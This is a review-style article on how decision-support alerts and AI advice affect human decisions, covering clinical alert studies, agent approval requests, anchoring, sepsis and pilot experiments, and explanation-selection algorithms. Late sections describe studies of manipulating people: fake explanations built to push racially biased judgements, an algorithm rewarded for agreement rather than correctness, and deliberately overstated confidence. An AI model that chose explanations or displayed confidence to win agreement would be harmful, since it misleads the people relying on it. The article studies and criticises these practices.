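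Hospital doctors respond very differently to alerts of different severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. Only 1% of those with a "reminder" were withdrawn or otherwise never issued, compared with 54% of those with a "warning" and 97% of those with a "mandatory" alert. But a reminder required no response, a warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason, and a mandatory alert required a revision. The doctors may have been responding to the extra work as much as to the severity. A mandatory alert is also more than advice, because the doctor can't ignore it.

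*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes an older analysis of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe interaction warnings at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the other. This comparison has a similar weakness, because with only two hospitals, other differences between them could explain much of the gap.

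The Shanghai data also show that people don't necessarily ignore flags when there are many of them. In April 2024 pharmacists corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. The spray had been flagged two to four times a month, but in May it was flagged 3,022 times. Over the year, 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray were not issued. It probably helped that the rule concerned a specific dose that was easy to fix.

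### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Prescribers are much less receptive to most drug alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that a hospital in Alabama generated in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

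Many of these alerts gave the prescriber little information. Fewer than 10% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was on record. Masud and colleagues suggest the hospital could perhaps suppress between 50% and 70% of the alerts on these grounds. They acknowledge that doctors may also override alerts because they now dismiss almost any pop-up automatically. In informal conversations, physicians said they often expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them.

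The override rate doesn't distinguish sensible dismissals from careless ones, so someone has to read the patients' records. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, did this for 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate, and considered 340 of the doctors' 355 overrides justified. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, more than half. The sample came from alerts that doctors often overrode, which probably makes the system look worse than it was.

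Park and colleagues also found that computer logs can greatly overstate acceptance. The logs showed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

Choosing alerts more carefully seems to help, but a "very severe" label doesn't guarantee that an alert is useful. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of all the alerts, so fixing a single rule could have removed many of them. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers checked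 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts and found about a third of those overrides inappropriate.

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for such mistakes, but it could arise in at least two ways. People may have too many alerts to sort through at once, or gradually stop noticing a familiar one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

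The results favour overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. (An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial.)

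If the extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance, going from three reminders per visit to four would lead clinicians to accept about 7% fewer in total, because the number of reminders is multiplied by 1.33 and the acceptance rate by 0.7. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways.

Repeat warnings look like the easiest to cut. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians were more likely to accept a warning if more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription, so the study suggests letting them "snooze" the warning for a year.

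### Learning when to advise a particular person

A fixed threshold doesn't account for what the person was about to do. Noti and Chen trained a model to do so, again using predictions about pretrial release. Each participant first estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release. The model then used the case and both estimates, the participant's and the algorithm's, to show the algorithm's estimate only when it was probably the more accurate one. In the experiment, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

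| When participants saw advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Every time | 0.770 |
| When the trained model expected it to help (37% of the time) | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than their own estimate | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The trained model was right about when to advise 74% of the time. The last row of the table shows how much a model that was always right about this could add.

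Participants also took rarer advice more seriously. When advice appeared every time, they adopted it exactly in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from their own estimate, compared with 73.5% when it appeared only at times the model selected. Better timing can't be the whole reason, because people who received advice at random times adopted it in 68.3% of such cases. Another drawback of constant advice was that participants began to imitate the algorithm. It never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero themselves, although people's zero predictions had been unusually accurate.

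The average score improved, but one type of error became more common. Compared with constant advice, selective advice led participants to rate fewer harmless defendants as high-risk (23% instead of 38%) but miss more of those who went on to break the terms (51% instead of 42%). Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. The participants were online workers, and judges may respond differently.

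Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, go further by modelling the individual. Their algorithm, TeamRules, estimates how likely a person is to accept contradictory advice on a given case, largely from how confident the person is. It then learns simple if-then rules that minimise the total penalty for wrong final decisions and contradictions. The penalty for each contradiction is a fraction of the penalty for a wrong decision. If that fraction is zero, the system can contradict the person whenever that might help. If it is one, the system stays silent, because the effort of resolving a contradiction cancels out the gain.

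The tests of TeamRules used only simulated people. In one test with loan data, the simulated person accepted advice only on cases they already got right. TeamRules learned to give no advice, which left the error rate at 22%, while a method that always gave advice raised it to 41%. With a more sensible simulated person, TeamRules reduced the error rate from 22.9% to 21.1%.

TeamRules withholds advice that the person will probably reject, which seems wrong for high-stakes work. By the flagging rule, a warning with a one-in-five chance of success is still worth raising if the error could kill someone. Withholding advice this way also gives the most stubborn people the least help. A later paper, *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024), puts more weight on the setting and argues for advisers that balance better decisions against the burden of advising in each context.

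In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found that asking for human attention wherever the person and the AI differ most worked poorly in a simulation of peer review. An AI rated ten aspects of each scientific paper, and a selection rule chose three for human review. The best rule predicted the paper's overall score almost as well as human ratings of all ten aspects did, but choosing by disagreement did substantially worse. If an AI is always two points too generous, for example, a human rating adds little because the gap, though large, is predictable. The study used stand-ins for human ratings, which a language model had extracted from existing reviews.

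### AI agents that ask for approval

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as editing files or running commands, and the person is there to help or approve. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study when such an agent should ask the person. Their method doesn't require anyone to put a number on how bad an error is. Instead, a developer limits how often the agent may fail to ask when help would have improved the result, and the agent asks as rarely as it can within that limit. The system in the worked example misses 6 of 60 errors, so it would just meet a limit of 10%.

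Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is again a threshold, this time on the chance that help would improve the result. The agent can find out whether help was useful only by asking for it, so their algorithm also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold and uses the answers to adjust the threshold.

They tested the method on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, using three fairly small models. On their own, the models were bad at identifying when they needed help. The versions of the algorithm that learned from a numerical representation of each task asked for help less often in all 12 combinations of task and model, while failing to ask for needed help at about the same rate.

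The help in these tests came from datasets and a stronger model, and real people may be less useful. Someone who approves everything never improves the result, so the algorithm would learn to almost stop asking them, and its measured rate of missed help would be zero.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Like the radiologists' high rate of agreement with their AI tool, this is weak evidence that people approve without checking. Figures the company published a month earlier are more informative about how people supervise the agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had probably switched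 from approving each step to watching for problems.

Developers can also reduce the need to ask. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the internet, cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. The sandbox limits the damage an unapproved action can do, so fewer actions need a person's approval.

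## What a disagreement means and how to present it

A well-timed flag can still be useless if the person can't tell why the system disagrees. The system may have data that a doctor lacks, it may lack something she knows, or one of them may have made a mistake. She should respond differently in each case.

### Five sources of disagreement

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old comes to an emergency department short of breath. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Lung clots can be fatal, and the standard treatment is blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, and guidelines are unclear on whether a clot this small needs treatment. A decision support system recommends a full dose of blood thinners.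 The doctor, Parker, would rather give none and monitor the patient closely.

Pozzi and colleagues trace such disagreements to differences in the two sides' evidence, the weight they give it, the risk they accept, and their values. The table adds plain mistakes as another cause and fills in the example with invented details.

| Source | How it could arise here | What Parker should do |
|---|---|---|
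| Different information | The system has the scan and the record. Parker has also examined the patient, who is stable. | Work out whether the missing facts would change the advice |
| Different reading of the same information | Both have the history of bleeding, but Parker thinks it makes another bleed much likelier. | Check the two estimates against research, or ask a specialist |
| Different thresholds for acting | Both put the risk from the clot at 3%. The system recommends treatment above 2%, Parker above 5%. | Find out who set the system's threshold and why |
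| Different values | The system's advice aims to prevent clots. The patient dreads another bleed. | Ask the patient |
| Plain mistake | The record contains another patient's kidney results. | Correct the record and run the system again |

More data would not settle a disagreement about values. Suppose everyone accepts that treating 100 patients like this one would prevent three serious clots and cause four major bleeds. Someone who thinks a clot is twice as bad as a bleed should treat, but someone who thinks they are equally bad should not. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, both choices can be cautious, since treating guards against clots and not treating guards against bleeding. Thresholds often have such value judgments built in, perhaps by a software vendor who doesn't know the patient.

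Parker could also compromise on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues present this as a way to give the system's advice some weight without simply following or overruling it. The compromise makes sense if Parker and the system have different parts of the evidence, but not if the system has the wrong patient's results. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject any single protocol for all disagreements, including rules about who should prevail.

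### Why the order matters

Agreement between a doctor and a system is reassuring only if they reached their answers separately. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right and their errors are independent. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose the doctor sees the system's answer first and adopts it in half of all cases. They then agree in 84% of cases but are right in only 86% of those. If the doctor always adopts the system's answer, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the doctor's agreement adds nothing. In practice, doctors and systems get some of the same cases wrong, so agreement is less reassuring than in this example even when they answer separately.

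Few people copy advice outright, but early information tends to pull later judgments towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor either before or after the background information, then estimated a quantity. Their estimates were closer to the anchor when they saw it first, at an average distance of 51% of the gap between the anchor and the true value, compared with 68% when they saw it second.

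Time pressure seems to make experts rely more on the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much pathology experts' final estimates depended on their own first estimate and on the AI's advice. Under time pressure, the weight on the advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Giving the advice about half the weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since it makes sense to average two equally good estimates. But the increase is hard to justify, because hurrying the expert doesn't make the AI more accurate.

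One remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, lists variants in which the software delays its output, shows it only on request, or withholds it until the person has decided. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

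A newer trial compared the two orders directly and found little difference in overall performance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 they had set up as a diagnostic partner. Some doctors could use it from the start. Others first worked with ordinary resources such as search engines and medical references, then submitted their answers to the AI and revised them. The software could also produce a summary of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticism of both.

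| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the AI-first and doctor-first groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so anything that moved them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The same influence would do harm in cases where the AI is wrong. Even in the doctor-first group, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell after the AI's input in 8% of cases, although it rose in 36%.

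The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Its instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time. When the AI had not received any doctor's answers, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses 3% of the time. Since the instruction wasn't enough, a safer design would generate the AI's answer before the doctor's enters the prompt, so that each answers before seeing the other's view.

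Accuracy alone therefore gives no clear reason to prefer one order. A better reason to ask the person first is that the hospital then has two separate opinions, so it can treat a disagreement as a warning and an agreement as some reassurance. Asking the person first takes more effort and, as the puzzle experiments suggested, may make people somewhat stubborn.

### One recommendation or several options: the sepsis experiment

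In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found no support for many designers' expectation that looser advice, such as a list of options, protects people from bad recommendations by leaving them more to think about.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team's model finds the 100 most similar past patients, compares their death rates under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest rate. In the records of 6,928 other patients, following the model's advice was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for some groups of complex patients, such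 as those with abnormal results in many organ systems.

The experiment used six of these complex cases. Each of 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six of them, including one without advice. The team randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice for the rest: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating for that patient.

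| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that any form of advice is better than none.

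The physicians outperformed the recommendations they saw by a surprising margin. They chose the exact recommended plan in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for physicians without advice, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. That looks like over-reliance, but poor recommendations also seemed to move physicians to neighbouring plans, one step away in fluids or vasopressors, which were optimal far more often than plans further away. For a 63-year-old with a kidney infection, a plan that made the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid became 24 percentage points more common. The model couldn't have recommended it, because its 12 combinations included no conditional plans.

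The lists of options had less useful effects. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for physicians who saw no advice. Again, the quality of the advice made no significant difference. When the AI wrongly told physicians to avoid a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Written comments suggest why. Seven physicians said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Other physicians, mostly in the options-to-consider group, complained about conflicting advice, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". In the options-to-avoid group, 23 said they would rather be told what to do. Across all three groups, 23 physicians wanted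 a causal explanation of the advice, and 17 said the advice was useless unless the system considered more of the patient's context.

Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that a simple recommendation leaves physicians more mental effort to spend on the patient. That is plausible, but they used only six cases and looked at neighbouring plans only after collecting the data. They also compared groups of physicians without recording anyone's plan before the advice appeared, so individuals may not have revised their plans in the way the averages suggest.

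### Cues that change how doctors think

An earlier study from the same research group, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about individual reasoning. In it, 25 doctors in advanced training thought aloud while deciding on four sepsis cases, three of them with AI. The researchers also followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds. The researchers divided the AI's output into eight kinds of cue, including risk scores, recommended plans, unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done for similar patients.

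Cues about what other doctors had done were good at making participants question their own decisions. One planned to stop fluids and give a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, but after seeing the figures said, "Interesting... pretty much nobody did that," and looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid. Merely mentioning a treatment also led more doctors to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw a mention of diuretics considered using them, compared with one of the six who had no AI.

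A cue can help even when it is out of date. For a woman with pneumonia, the software highlighted a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw the highlighted history spent extra time on the contradiction and decided that her heart could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. But the researchers saw no effect from listing the ways a patient was typical.

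Doctors wanted to form their own impression before seeing unusual features, and found such cues most useful when a patient wasn't improving. The study did not measure whether any cue led to better decisions, so it is more useful as a source of designs to test than as evidence that they work.

### Probabilities, evidence and a request to look again

A person can judge how seriously to take an objection if it comes with a calibrated probability, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) notes that several studies found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on it appropriately, but that models can also be confidently wrong. Vague wording is harder to use. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI said only that a person in a picture was "more likely" to be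 over or under 21. Participants may not have treated this as evidence of any definite strength, understandably, since the phrase covers both 51% and 99%.

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, Miller argues that recommendations take control away from people and don't fit how they make decisions, so the system should instead help them evaluate several hypotheses. For the patient with the lung clot, the system would list the evidence for and against full treatment, a short course and monitoring, and let Parker choose.

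The results so far are modest. Fischer describes a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which showing physicians evidence for and against did not make them more accurate, although they liked being prompted to reflect. The options shown in the sepsis experiment didn't help either, but they are a weak test of Miller's idea because they came without arguments on each side. Evaluative AI also gives people more to read, so it suits a difficult treatment decision better than a routine prescription.

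A system that only asks people to look again gives them no answer to copy. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that shows pathologists suspicious regions of a tissue image without revealing whether the model classified them as tumour. Its designers set the threshold low, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in those regions can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. This works because the pathologist knows where to look. A doctor who is told only that something in a long record deserves attention may have to repeat the whole assessment. Fischer suggests asking a specific question instead, such as whether the doctor would recommend the same treatment if the patient were two years older.

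### Supporting a flight diversion as it develops

All these messages arrive when a decision is due, but a system can also help earlier. Zhang and colleagues studied diversions, in which pilots can't reach the planned airport and have to choose another. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with one of four versions of a support tool. All four displayed the same table of nearby airports. One version recommended up to three of them once an emergency began. Another only highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third highlighted problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency. The fourth had no AI.

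In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which would also be diverting to Hanover. Such diversions had filled Hanover during a real closure.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
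| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations differed significantly from having no AI, and with eight pilots per group, the ranking of the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Highlights also influenced some pilots, who leaned towards Hanover after the tool marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, even though they considered those runways safe.

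Early support may also save time. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version chose an airport 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.073). Many pilots with the combined version had already planned for an urgent landing at Casablanca, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the process.

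One pilot compared this to how crews already work. If a captain announces a preferred airport, the first officer will probably just agree, so this pilot keeps the question open: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy."

### What a good objection contains

Parker can respond sensibly only if the message helps identify the source of the disagreement. It should say what differs, why, how sure the system is and what information it lacks. With invented figures, it might read:

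> You plan to monitor without treatment. The system recommends full-dose blood thinners, mainly because it estimates this patient's risk of bleeding at 3%, which is lower than usual for a patient with this history. It estimates the risk of a serious clot without treatment at 4%. In similar cases, specialists have agreed with its recommendation 70% of the time. It has no information about today's examination or the patient's wishes.

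Showing doctors where they and the system disagree lets them accept part of the advice. In the sepsis experiment, physicians tended to accept the recommended fluids and adjust the vasopressors.

The reason should be something that the doctor can check, since explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Here she can compare the 3% with published bleeding rates. (Which explanations persuade a particular person is a separate question, and the one that Chan and colleagues' algorithm addresses.)

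The 70% is a track record she can weigh against her own judgment. It is more useful than a general accuracy figure because the sepsis model did well on average but worse on the complex patients for whom doctors most wanted help.

Warnings about gaps in the system's information need the most specific wording. In the flight study, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered what the tool took into account, for instance whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. The researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. Traffic was missing, yet six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations overlooked it. A line saying "Traffic diverted from Hamburg not included" might have helped more than the general warning, but the designers would have had to anticipate that gap.

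## An algorithm that learns which explanations change a person's mind

Doctors differ in what convinces them. One may want to see similar past patients, while another wants to know which test result led to the recommendation. Ardent, the algorithm that Chan and colleagues propose, learns which kinds of explanation change a particular person's mind and shows those first. Its only feedback is the action the person finally takes.

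### How Ardent works

Ardent assumes a simple model of how people respond to explanations. The person starts with a belief about which action is best, such as 50% for treating a patient and 50% for not treating. After each explanation, the person multiplies the belief in each action by a number, *q*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new belief in *a* ∝ old belief in *a* × *q*(*e*, *x*, *a*)

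Here *e* is the type of explanation, *x* is the case and *a* is the action. The number *q* reflects how likely the person thinks such an explanation would be if *a* were the best action. Suppose *q* is 10 for treating and 1 for not treating. A 50% belief in treating then rises to 10/11, or 91%, while a 10% belief rises only to 53%. The model also assumes that people act in proportion to their beliefs, so someone with a 91% belief in treating does so 91% of the time. (The published formula also multiplies by the explanation's position in the sequence, but this has no effect, because the factor is the same for every action.)

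Ardent doesn't know the values of *q* and has to infer them:

1. It keeps a large set of guesses, each of which is a complete table of *q* values with a weight for how plausible it is.
2. When a case arrives, it draws one guess at random, favouring those with more weight, and treats it as true.
3. It ranks the types of explanation by how strongly they favour the system's proposal under that guess, and shows them in that order until the person stops asking.
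4. It observes the final action and gives more weight to guesses that made this action likely.
5. It draws a new set of guesses from the plausible ones, with small random changes.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using what already works. Ardent tries many orders early on, when the guesses differ widely, and settles on one as the guesses converge. The weighted set of guesses is a particle filter, which approximates a calculation that has no exact solution here.

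Ardent learns from the final action alone, so people don't have to rate every explanation, which some earlier systems required. But if someone views three explanations and then switches, that action doesn't show which one was responsible, so Ardent has to work it out over many cases. In a simulation with four possible actions, it needed about 1,000 guesses to beat a random order reliably.

### A simulated clinician

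Chan and colleagues first tested Ardent on a simulated clinician with two types of patient. The first type are usually healthy and need no treatment, and the clinician is right about them 90% of the time. The second type need treatment, but the clinician can only guess. The machine has the opposite strengths. One of the two explanations has a *q* of 10 for treating the second type, and every other *q* is 1.

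| | First type, reported | Second type, reported | Second type, from the stated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Machine alone | 50% | 90% | n/a |
| Clinician with a random explanation | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Clinician with Ardent | 90% | 75%, rising to 95% | 70%, rising to 91% |

The last column doesn't match the reported results. The convincing explanation raises a 50% belief to 91% and no further, because the other explanation has no effect. The clinician would reach the reported 95% by being right whenever either party was. Perhaps the simulation used a slightly different rule from the published one. The discrepancy is small, and Ardent beats random explanations either way.

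A more serious limitation is that nothing can change the simulated clinician's mind about the first type of patient, for whom the machine is unreliable. Bad advice is therefore harmless by assumption. Suppose instead that some explanation had a *q* of 10 for whichever action the machine proposed. The clinician's accuracy on the first type would then fall from 90% to 73%, and Ardent would learn to show that explanation first.

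### Seventy hard images

The test with real people is more informative. Chan and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers from their institution to classify 70 tiny, blurry photographs of objects and animals such as trucks, frogs and cats. They chose images that people or neural networks often get wrong. Each volunteer named the object, saw the machine's answer, and could then click through five kinds of explanation. Two highlighted the parts of the image that most influenced the machine, two showed similar training images, and one showed the smallest patch whose removal would change the machine's answer.

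| | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% (± 6.2) |
| People with the explanation they had picked as their favourite | 75.7% (± 4.0) |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% (± 3.8) |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% (± 5.0) |

Volunteers using Ardent also viewed 31% fewer explanations than those given a random order. The poor result for favourites supports learning from what people do, since the explanation they liked at the start apparently wasn't the one that helped them most.

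The volunteers' accuracy rose by 11 points. If Ardent had simply made them more compliant, it should have fallen towards 50%, because the machine was much less accurate than they were. The volunteers must have accepted the machine's answer mostly when it was right, which is good evidence that explanations can inform as well as persuade.

But each of the three groups had only about 11 people. Also, no group saw the machine's answers without explanations, and seeing the answer "frog" may be enough to make someone look at an orange blob again. The comparison between Ardent and a random order avoids this second problem because both groups saw the answers.

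### Agreement is not accuracy

Chan and colleagues want explanations to justify the system's advice when it is right and to expose the error when it is wrong. Ardent's objective covers only the first aim, because it maximises how often the person takes the system's proposed action, whether or not that action is right.

Ardent therefore counts an explanation that exposes a mistake as a failure. When the person rejects the bad advice, Ardent records that the explanation did not lead to agreement, and it tends to place that type later in the order for similar cases. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person is undecided between two actions and the system is right 80% of the time. One type of explanation favours the system's proposal by 10 to 1 in every case. The other favours it by 10 to 1 when the system is right and opposes it by 10 to 1 when the system is wrong.

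| Explanation | Person takes the proposed action | Person takes the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Always persuasive | 91% | 75% |
| Persuasive only when the system is right | 75% | 91% |

Ardent would learn to prefer the first and couldn't detect the mistake, because the final action doesn't show who was right. This is odd given that Chan and colleagues criticise commercial recommender systems for trying to get people to pick what the model recommends.

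### Whether honest explanations are enough

As a safeguard against manipulation, Ardent can choose only among explanations that show something about how the model reached its answer. If the model called a cat a frog because of the grass in the background, highlighting the grass should reveal the mistake.

The limit does prevent one serious kind of abuse. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models to predict how people respond to explanations that score the importance of each feature. They then used the models to find scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The scores started as random numbers and only had to add up to support for the AI's recommendation. In one task, they aimed to make participants predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

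In three of the four tasks, the fake explanations made decisions significantly less fair on at least one of two measures. Participants rated the fake explanations about as transparent and useful as genuine ones. Ardent can't alter an explanation, but it can still select the most persuasive genuine one, and a study of doctors suggests that genuine evidence can mislead too.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but how they responded when the AI disagreed with them depended heavily on the citations.

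| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to trust the citations. When most of those who rated a question saw support in at least one source, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Overall, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and physicians may have seen more support for answers they already found plausible. Still, an algorithm that chose citations to maximise agreement would select those that appeared to support the AI's answer in both rows, which would be harmful in the bottom row.

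In other experiments, plain-language explanations also made people agree with the AI more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or students' grades with help from GPT-4o. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance seemed to be on wrong predictions.

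So the safeguard isn't enough by itself. It probably works best when the person can check the explanation against the case, as anyone can with a picture of a frog. It is much weaker when checking takes expertise or time, as it often does in high-stakes work.

A more direct remedy would be to change the algorithm's objective. Where the truth emerges later, for example from a biopsy, the algorithm could learn from whether the final decision was right. Where it doesn't, the algorithm could combine the answer a person would probably give alone with the AI's answer to get a better estimate than either, then steer the person towards that estimate rather than the AI's answer. Li and Yin tested this in a second experiment, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. These explanations were also artificial, so the approach still needs to be tested with genuine ones.

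### Overconfident advice

A system can also persuade people by overstating its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photo, spotted sarcasm, or guessed a person's income. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. They did so only about half the time. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

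Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The recommended answers stayed the same, but even advice that was close to chance now looked fairly confident. Accuracy improved in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks with British participants, the exaggerated advice raised accuracy more than honest advice did, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

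This worked because the advice was more accurate than the people. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, and unaided participants were right 64% of the time. The machine in the Ardent study was less accurate than the volunteers, so the same exaggeration would probably do harm there. Exaggeration also takes away information that a doctor needs when deciding whether to override the system. If it displays 90% both for advice that is almost certainly right and for advice that is little better than a guess, she can't tell which advice to question. If she finds out that the figures are exaggerated, she may stop believing them altogether.

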